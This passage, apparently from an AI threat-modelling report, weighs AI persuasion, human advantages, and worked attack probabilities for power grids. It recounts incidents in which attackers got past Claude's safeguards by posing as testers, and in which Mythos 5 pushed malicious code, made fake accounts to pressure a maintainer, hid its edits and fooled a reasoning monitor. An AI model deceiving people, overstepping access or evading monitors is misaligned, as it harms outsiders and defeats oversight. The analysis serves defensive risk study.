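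Tailoring has the weakest support. It helped by less than half a point in the largest test, and only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis explicitly tried it. But tailoring adds almost nothing to the cost of an AI-written message, so even a small gain could be worthwhile across millions of messages. A threat modeller should therefore assume that an attacker has unlimited competent persuaders, and treat an irresistible persuader as an unproven possibility.

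### What a catastrophe would require

The experiments mostly measured opinions about public policy, whereas a catastrophic plan would require people to act, or fail to act, in ways that depend on the plan.

| Use of persuasion | What the attacker needs | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an electorate | Small, lasting shifts in millions of people, despite rival campaigns | Shifts of opinion in paid volunteers, some lasting a month |
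| Recruiting willing helpers | A few people who will knowingly take serious risks | None |
| Recruiting unwitting helpers | Requests that look legitimate | The Russian front's employees |
| Misleading officials in a crisis | A false document or message that they believe for a few hours | Fake leaks that led to official denials |

The studies come closest to testing the first use, and researchers have tried to change views of candidates as well as policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. A shift of that size among all voters could decide a close election, but the participants heard from one chatbot in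 a quiet setting, while voters in a campaign hear from both sides for months. A changed election result is also not a catastrophe in itself, so a threat model would have to explain how the winner went on to cause mass harm or make themselves impossible to remove.

Recruiting helpers requires persuading far fewer people, so the average effect matters less than how the most receptive people respond. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their opinions, while the other 40 changed theirs a good deal early on and then partly changed back. GPT-5 could also influence opinions about participants' own decisions, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. But agreeing with a statement is much easier than resigning,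 and resigning is much easier than helping to make a weapon, which no ethics committee would let researchers test directly.

Contacting many people doesn't necessarily make up for a low success rate. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help with a dangerous plan, and one in 100 would report the approach to the police. An AI that contacted 100,000 people would find about ten helpers, but it would also cause about 1,000 reports. It would have only about a 1% chance of finding a helper before the first report. The attacker's chances would then depend on whether anyone connected the reports, which would be harder if each approach came from a different false identity. Police forces and companies that pooled such reports would be much more likely to notice the plan.

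Using unwitting helpers avoids most of this risk, because they don't know there is anything to report. The Russian front's employees show that people will work in good faith for an organisation that isn't what they think it is. Human operators appear to have set up the front, so the case doesn't show that an AI could do the recruiting alone. A similar deception could get a courier to deliver a package or a laboratory to carry out one innocent-looking step of a larger project. It requires a believable employer and ordinary pay rather than exceptional persuasiveness, so checks on customers by the courier or laboratory would do more to stop it than training staff to resist clever arguments.

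Misleading officials in a crisis requires even less lasting influence. In the Science study, most of the effect had faded after a month, but a forged order to shut down a power station has to be believed only until someone acts on it. The fake leaks in Latin America show that a false document can at least force a government to respond. None of the experiments tested people under time pressure who had the authority to take a dangerous action. However skilled the forger, operators can protect themselves by confirming every such order through a separate channel, such as a call to a number they already have.

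## Where humans keep the advantage

An AI that recruited people would need them mainly for work it does badly or can't do at all. Humans are still better at physical work, long jobs with unclear goals, and tasks that require local knowledge. They can also sign contracts and keep working when a data centre loses power.

Such advantages can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 includes only puzzles that untrained people can solve, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A threat model that relies on a human advantage should use a recent measurement of it, if one exists.

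### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can do a freelance job well enough for a paying client. Its 240 real projects, described in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

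The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index.

| Date | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

People still do better work on most of the projects, but the gap is closing quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest figure, about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

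Giving the agents more time, software and feedback probably explains part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first tests allowed one hour per project and supplied little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours and over 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would. An attacker could make similar improvements, so the later scores are a better guide to what a skilled user can do with a model.

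On this index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as human working time rose, which contradicts the assumption behind time horizons that jobs which take people longer are harder for AI. Models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does fairly quickly, yet they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The step that stops an AI in a long attack may therefore be one that a person could do quickly, and a time horizon would not reveal it.

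The projects are also more self-contained than most work. Brand and Burnham point out that each brief contains everything the agent needs, and that the agent delivers its work without asking the client any questions.

### Long days and local knowledge

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked simulated nine-hour days. Their duties changed, and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

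Even with the best result, a long unsupervised operation would be unreliable. If each day's outcome were independent, Fable 5.2 would have a 16% chance of completing five days in a row and about a one-in-1,400 chance of completing 20. A person who corrected its mistakes each evening would greatly improve those odds.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that researchers should measure reliability separately from capability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, he says that the consequences of errors explain much of the difference between where agents work well and where they don't. When a research assistant makes a mistake, the user can correct the report, but a shopping agent's mistake spends real money. He expects agents to learn to handle unusual cases largely by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. Cotra asks whether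 training on games, code and simulations could teach them this sooner, and Narayanan agrees that if it did, that would count against his view.

Some of what people learn at work is hard to find in writing. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that people pick up information by copying habits and by using things that others have built. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from undocumented knowledge that went into building it. An attacker who breaks into a company's network can read its manuals and emails, but may not know which alarms the night shift ignores.

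The closest measurement comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models had to gather the context they needed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring guide. In February, AI had failed every task when one Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own job. The improvement suggests the gap is narrowing, although the two tests used different tasks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even those models did not meet the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The October test had only 11 tasks, so its scores are rough (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

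### Physical work

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This assessment leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and Mollick still finds important gaps in the intellectual computer tasks it covers. These gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe and probably harder for a threat modeller to list.

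Models are improving quickly at controlling simulated robots. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on one such benchmark, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, have also designed three working electronic devices from scratch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The human advantage is therefore shrinking in design and simulation, but neither result shows how well a model would control a real robot in an unfamiliar building.

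Copying a model also helps less with physical work. Ten thousand copies of a model that controls robots would need ten thousand robots. Somebody would have to make, deliver and repair those robots, and they would face the same physical delays as people.

### Legal standing and data centres

Grace argues that much of a person's power comes from their place in society, including having a job, a wage and the rights of a citizen. An AI without legal rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics, and the money it earned would probably go to its owner. People also have reason to withhold sensitive jobs from an AI whose values they can't check, even if it does the work well.

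Humans have legal standing, which no benchmark measures. Only a change in the law, not better training, could give an AI legal standing. An AI can get around this by using someone else's identity. For example, a criminal who directs an agent can supply a bank account and sign the lease on a warehouse. The lack of legal standing is therefore a more serious obstacle for an AI acting on its own than for one with human help.

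A model that runs in data centres can become unavailable overnight. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes how US export controls interrupted the Remote Labor Index test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. Anthropic later restored access, and the test produced the 15.8% score. An attacker who relied on the model would have lost access when the testers did.

Such an attacker could switch to an open-weight model and accept weaker results. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, which is close to AISI's estimate. A skill available only through one company's servers today may be available in a downloadable model by next summer, though running it will still require suitable hardware.

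### When a weakness blocks a harm

Suppose an attacker wants to wreck the machinery in a power station, and the attack has four steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

This can't be higher than the smallest of the four numbers, so the weakest skill sets the limit. The table uses invented figures for a criminal, an AI, and a team of the two that gives each step to whichever is better at it.

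| Step | Criminal alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Reach the control system | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Write commands that damage the machinery | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Disable a safety switch by hand | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| All four steps | 0.1% | 1.3% | 32% |

The AI is excellent at three of the steps but still fails almost every time. Making it perfect at those three would raise its chance of success to only 2%. Adding an accomplice who can walk up to the switch would raise it to 32%, about 25 times the AI's chance alone. Even with a one-in-five chance that the accomplice goes to the police first, the chance of success would be 26%.

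Coey uses the same multiplication to model ordinary work, and finds that very uneven AI can be valuable if people take over the tasks it does badly. This depends on how easily the job divides into separate tasks. Some messy jobs can't be divided, so using the AI's best work means accepting its mistakes too. Attacks probably vary in the same way. It is easier to have an accomplice flip a switch than to split a delicate negotiation between a person and an AI.

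A tool can also fill the gap, and the defender may be the one who installs it. If the power station replaced its hand-operated switch with one that engineers could control over the network, the last step would become another software task. If the AI had an 80% chance of completing that step, it would have a 52% chance of carrying out the whole attack alone. Attackers can also look for a station that has already made this change. An AI's weakness therefore prevents a harm only if every practical route to that harm requires the ability the AI lacks.

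The calculation is different when one success is enough. Suppose an attacker only wants to get into a network and has three independent ways to try. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

An AI with a 3% chance of tricking an employee, a 1% chance of guessing a password and a 40% chance of finding a software flaw breaks in 42% of the time. If it lost its two weaker skills, it would still break in 40% of the time. Halving its chance of finding a flaw would cut the total to 23%, so the defender should start with software flaws.

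Narayanan objects that arguments about attackers needing only one flaw leave out layered defences. If an intruder with a 42% chance of getting in must then pass two further controls, with a 30% chance of passing each, the overall chance of success falls to about 4%. With these layers, the attacker must succeed at every step instead of finding a single flaw. The AI's weaknesses then matter again if the new layers test something it does badly.

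### Whether unevenness makes AI safer

Morris and colleagues present two opposing views of how unevenness affects risk. On one view, a very uneven system may be safer because it is a specialist that can't carry out a plan across many fields by itself. It needs people to do what it can't, so they are likely to oversee it more closely. Such a system is arguably less likely to escape human control than one that is competent at everything.

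But the same system may be more dangerous because it combines great skill with poor judgement. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. For example, an agent that controls a water company's software and is told to cut the electricity bill might switch off the pumps that keep the water clean. Coey gives a misuse example of a model that is good at explaining bioweapons but bad at evaluating moral intent.

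These views mostly concern different harms. Dependence on people is a real obstacle for an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, but it gives little protection against misuse, because the person misusing the AI can supply whatever the AI lacks. In an accident, that dependence helps only if someone understands what the system is doing in time to stop it.

Even an AI acting alone may not need people who understand its plan. The employees of the Russian front organisation did useful work apparently without knowing its purpose. Cotra and Narayanan also discuss a future in which competition forces companies to leave their decisions to AI, and human chief executives are only formally in charge. An AI in that position would still need people to sign off on its decisions, but not to help make them. Narayanan expects companies to become as dependent on AI as they are on the internet, but gradually,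 over decades, and he isn't sure that this would be a safety risk. Cotra worries that AI companies could reach that point within a few years by using AI mainly to build better AI.

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's general level of ability as well as its greatest strengths, because complex attacks require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, across 23 kinds of freelance work, suggests that the general level is rising fast. Their argument that AI is safer because it needs people is therefore weaker now than when they made it in January 2026. The size of either effect is still unknown, and they call for research on how unevenness relates to real risks.

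### People with tools as the rival

Grace objects to comparing AI agents with unaided people, because people's tools improve as AI does. The better comparison is with a person using the best non-agentic tools, which do a piece of work on request but leave the goal and the plan to the user. An art-making agent in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. Grace argues that a smaller gap would make any loss of human control slower and easier to prevent, not that people with tools would win.

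Agents would keep some advantages over humans using tools, because an equivalent tool might not exist and an agent can take the final goal into account at every step. Using a tool also takes extra time, which Grace expects to matter mainly for brief, fast tasks. For example, someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to find a calculator.

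Whether the objection holds depends on how long human review takes relative to the task. Suppose an agent and a tool work equally fast, but a person has to approve what the tool does. On a research problem that takes 40 hours, an hour of review adds only 2.5% to the time. If the task is to block an intruder, and the software needs ten seconds but the person needs ten minutes to approve the action, the response takes 61 times as long as the agent's.

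Grace recognises this exception for rapidly changing situations, and computer security is a real example. Narayanan describes the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA that ended in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended against each other. Defences had to work in seconds instead of days or weeks, so a defender who waited for human approval would have lost. Narayanan considers this speed necessary if defenders are to have the advantage.

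Review can also be the slow step in work that isn't urgent when there is a lot to check. By late May, for example, outside firms had reviewed less than a tenth of the possible software flaws that Claude Mythos had found. In such cases, an agent's lead over people with tools depends on how much of its work can safely go unchecked.

Letting AI do the checking doesn't yet solve this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human judges' overall acceptance rate on older models. On newer models it accepted far too much, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, when human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model. Catching the fake required opening the model in the right software, a skill that both the AI judges and the AI workers lacked.

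Mathematics is an exception because software can check a formal proof. Grace suggested that, if the objection were right, tools would do most of the large one-off tasks, such as advanced science. But 10,000 agents did most of the work on the Navier–Stokes proof, although people steered them.

Slow review is usually a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can often let an agent act unchecked because most failures do the attacker little harm, whereas a hospital whose agent shuts down the wrong server may harm patients. But for an attacker with months to plan a single attack, a non-agentic tool could, by Grace's argument, be almost as useful as an agent. Cutting off the model's internet access would do little to stop that attacker, who can carry out the model's instructions by hand.

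## Which advantages mattered in recent incidents

Tests and worked examples can suggest which of AI's advantages matter, but attackers choose which to use. Since November 2025, companies and governments have described enough incidents to compare lists of these advantages with what happened.

### A spying campaign run mostly by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

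The main advantage was cheap, fast labour. If agents do 80% of the work without taking up staff time, the same people can run five times as many operations, and at 90% they can run ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's work. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered.

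People chose the targets and made the important decisions. They also got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic could read the group's requests, so it is well placed to know what Claude did. The link to the Chinese state is harder for outsiders to check, since Anthropic named no victims and published few of the technical traces other investigators would need.

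The group also depended on a model that ran on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could close the group's accounts. Many attackers in 2026 have avoided that weakness by using open-weight models or buying access from illegal resellers.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct AI agents through an attack and were originally designed for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the most prominent. Attackers reportedly used it to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

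The NCSC says the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. However, it found that the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and said the tools they use give a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This is close to the threat one would predict from a list of AI's advantages, in which cheap, tireless attackers target organisations that human attackers would have ignored.

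The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. That matters less to an attacker who tries hundreds of organisations and needs only one that isn't monitoring for attacks. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

Three weeks earlier, officials had given a different impression. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing vulnerabilities in record numbers, with the Linux kernel project alone fixing more than a thousand in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, such as exposed keys, rather than newly discovered flaws.

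The NCSC's judgement that the attacks are not novel may not hold for long. A week after making it, the agency called the defeat of AISI's hardest simulated network "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies. The attackers in the NCSC's account often use cheap open models rather than the closed models that beat the network, but the open models are only about six months behind.

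Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day). Nippon.com links many of the breaches to AI, but the total doesn't show how many attackers used it or what it did for them. A single break-in at a shared supplier could also produce reports from dozens of customers. The timing fits the British account, which makes a common cause more likely, but the count is weak evidence for any particular advantage.

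### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). The attackers prepared for months, during which they held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool, according to Futurism's 2026 report on Binance's investigation.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. An earlier theft supports this view. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and AI is not known to have played a part.

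On this account, people supplied the patience and deception, and AI gave them a way in. The lists of AI's advantages would have missed this danger because they cover what an AI can do for whoever runs it, not what a company's own AI could do for a thief. A thief gains little from controlling a tool that can only read help pages, but much more from one that can move money or change passwords. A threat modeller therefore needs to list the permissions of the target's AI systems as well as the abilities of the attacker's AI systems.

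Most of the evidence about the tool comes from Binance, which has reason to present the theft as sophisticated. Segal's interpretation is less flattering to the company, but he works in an industry that sells protection against such attacks.

### A model that attacked people outside its test

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of them.

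In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake accounts to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

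The test conditions contributed to this behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

Persistence and access mattered most. The agent kept looking for another route after the permitted ones had failed, and it found one through its internet connection. Its attempts at persuasion failed. Copying also played a small, unplanned part. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

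The attack resembles the one on XZ Utils, in which unfamiliar accounts pressed a volunteer maintainer to accept help. Anyone who had planned for a human adversary would have recognised it, and defences meant for people stopped it. This time the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed traffic going through an anonymity network and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI nevertheless says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

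A humanlike scenario would have been less accurate about the motive. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish the task it had been set, whereas stories about a hostile AI usually give it a secret aim. The agent also moved much faster than the XZ operation, which spent more than two years earning trust. All the unauthorised actions in AISI's test took place between 25 and 28 July.

### AISI's replays

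Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by returning the model to the moment before it submitted the code. They edited its running summary of earlier work to include clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let it continue with simulated tools and no internet access.

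With about four clues added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every replay, even with 16 clues. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", drawing whatever conclusion let it continue. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The team relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reveal why it acted.

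The team also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would behave the same way. Each scenario began after several permitted attempts had failed.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping short in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
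| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters for forecasting. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly stopped because of obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past them. The gap in GPT-5.5's abilities may have acted as a safeguard that the next round of training could remove.

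Some of the percentages are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

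### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic also found that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

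Anthropic had been investigating four similar incidents in its own tests, in which Claude models reached real systems. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. This went further than anything AISI found in its own test.

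Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After running its own replays, it withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. It still found no sign that the models in the four incidents had worked together or pursued goals beyond their tasks. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where the model isn't told to carry out a cyberattack.

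The biased reasoning also weakened a defence. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour. Defenders are therefore safer judging an agent by its actions than by its explanations.

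### Ordinary methods and generous access

Speed, persistence and low cost recur in these incidents, but none of the public accounts describe superhuman invention. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. By then, models could already find software flaws that specialists had missed, but they apparently had little need to. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents were long, lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

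Two advantages that rank high on the lists, running many copies and persuasion, have so far contributed less. No public account of these attacks clearly describes thousands of copies working on a single target, as they did in mathematics. Persuasion mattered at Binance, but people seem to have done the persuading. In the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, older methods contributed more than AI.

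Access was often as important as skill. Without an internet connection, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, however persistent it was. Access is also easier to change than skill. An organisation can cut an AI tool's permissions in an afternoon, but finding every flaw in its own software could take years. The NCSC says standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

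### What incident reports leave out

Most of these accounts come from organisations with something to gain or lose. An AI company that reports an attack shows that it is vigilant and that its product is powerful. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI's role makes a stunt less likely in the July incident, since AISI sells no models and had to admit its own mistakes. Anthropic's withdrawal of its first explanation is also more credible than a flattering claim would be, because it made the company look worse.

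Even organisations with complete records can overlook incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out the set containing the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI has reviewed about 40,000 of its older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A small company attacked by an outsider usually has far fewer records to search.

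The sample also overrepresents attacks that are easy to detect. Suppose attackers carry out 100 noisy attacks and 100 quiet ones, and defenders notice and report 80 of the noisy attacks but only 10 of the quiet ones. Noisy attacks will then make up 89% of the reported attacks, even though they were only half of all attacks. Attacks that use an unknown flaw are probably quiet. The lack of invention in the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially about intelligence agencies, which try hardest to stay hidden.

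None of these events was a catastrophe or came close to causing mass death. The attackers wanted money, information or test data, and could usually choose the easiest target. An attacker trying to black out a whole region would not have that choice, and would also have to keep the power off while engineers tried to restore it. Speed and persistence might not be enough for that, and the incidents so far provide almost no evidence about which advantages would be enough.

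## From a list of advantages to a ranked list of threats

Recent incidents show which advantages attackers use when they want money or data, but a threat model for catastrophic risk has to rank harms that have never happened. Other industries have faced this problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results. Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues explain that it needs adapting for AI because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI works in open-ended surroundings and can fail in ways nobody has listed.

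Researchers have adapted the approach either by starting with the properties of an AI system and looking for harms, or by starting with an attack and estimating how much AI would change it.

### Starting from the system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with the AI system's properties, which it calls aspects, and sorts them into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about fields such as biochemistry or human psychology. Affordances include internet access, and impact domains are the places where harm could occur, such as people's bodies, public infrastructure or ecosystems. An assessor divides each category into more specific entries, down to individual hazards, and adds any missing from the published list.

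The assessor then takes one aspect at a time, supposes that it reaches the highest level plausible for that system, and holds the others fixed. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. It is meant to find the level at which more of the same ability makes a new kind of harm possible. For each aspect, the assessor considers harms of competence, where the AI succeeds at something people don't want, and harms of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Finally, the assessor checks how pairs of aspects interact and traces the path from each aspect to a harm.

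Wisakanto and colleagues give up detail for breadth because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### Copying, step by step

A hypothetical case shows how the steps apply to copying. A criminal group rents hardware and runs an open-weight model that can sometimes break into an electricity company.

The number of copies is mainly an affordance, because it depends on hardware and money. A model's ability to install itself on other people's machines would be a capability. The distinction matters to defenders because closing the group's hosting account removes the affordance but would not stop a model that could spread by itself.

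For the bottleneck analysis, the assessor leaves the model's skill unchanged and raises the number of copies to the most the group could afford. Suppose a region has 30 electricity companies, each attack has an independent 10% chance of shutting one down, and the region goes dark if at least five fail on the same night. A human crew that can attack only five companies at once needs every attack to succeed, which has a chance of one in 100,000. Copies that attack all 30 at once have a 17.5% chance, so a practically impossible harm becomes a serious concern without any increase in the model's skill.

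The assessor can also look for the number of simultaneous attacks at which the danger begins. With ten, the chance of a blackout is only 0.2%, and with 20 it is 4.3%. A hosting company that stopped new customers from renting enough hardware for more than ten attacks would remove most of the risk from this group. The 17.5% figure assumes the attacks are independent, but if all 30 always succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 10%.

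A coordinated attack is a harm of competence, but copies of a model that the electricity companies run themselves could also cause harm through incompetence. If all 30 companies used the same model to manage maintenance and it misread a software update, the copies could all make the same mistake on the same morning. Someone who started by picturing an adversary might well overlook this risk because it involves no attacker. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat threat modelling as the part of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm. An assessor who also considers incompetence covers some of the rest of risk modelling.

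A threat can also come from a strength combined with a weakness. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 was good at attacking but bad at judging whether its target was real, and thousands of copies of it would share both traits.

The next step is to consider how the aspects interact. Copies with internet access and a means of payment could rent hardware for more copies. Fast copies could attack every company before the first victim had warned the others. The number of combinations grows quickly, since 20 aspects make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working through the pairs systematically but drawing larger combinations from threats that people have already recorded or imagined.

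Finally, the assessor traces the path in both directions. In the forward direction, many copies probe the companies' suppliers, and a few find passwords for remote maintenance and use them to reach the control systems. Working backwards from a week-long blackout, the assessor has to explain why engineers don't just switch everything back on. The attacker must have damaged equipment that takes a long time to replace, or must keep interfering with repairs. Extra copies don't guarantee either, so working backwards reveals a step that the forward path left out. It also suggests a defence, keeping spares of whatever takes longest to replace.

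In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a similar path in which copying is central. They argue that states have reason to build autonomous cyber weapons aimed at electricity, fuel and water, and that losing control of such a weapon could be catastrophic because it can replicate and spread. A robot that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither, though it does need suitable hardware. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind.

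### From a path to a number

To rank such paths, the assessor has to estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, because nobody has the data for precise figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise their formula for likelihood as

chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance someone misuses it × chance the misuse causes harm

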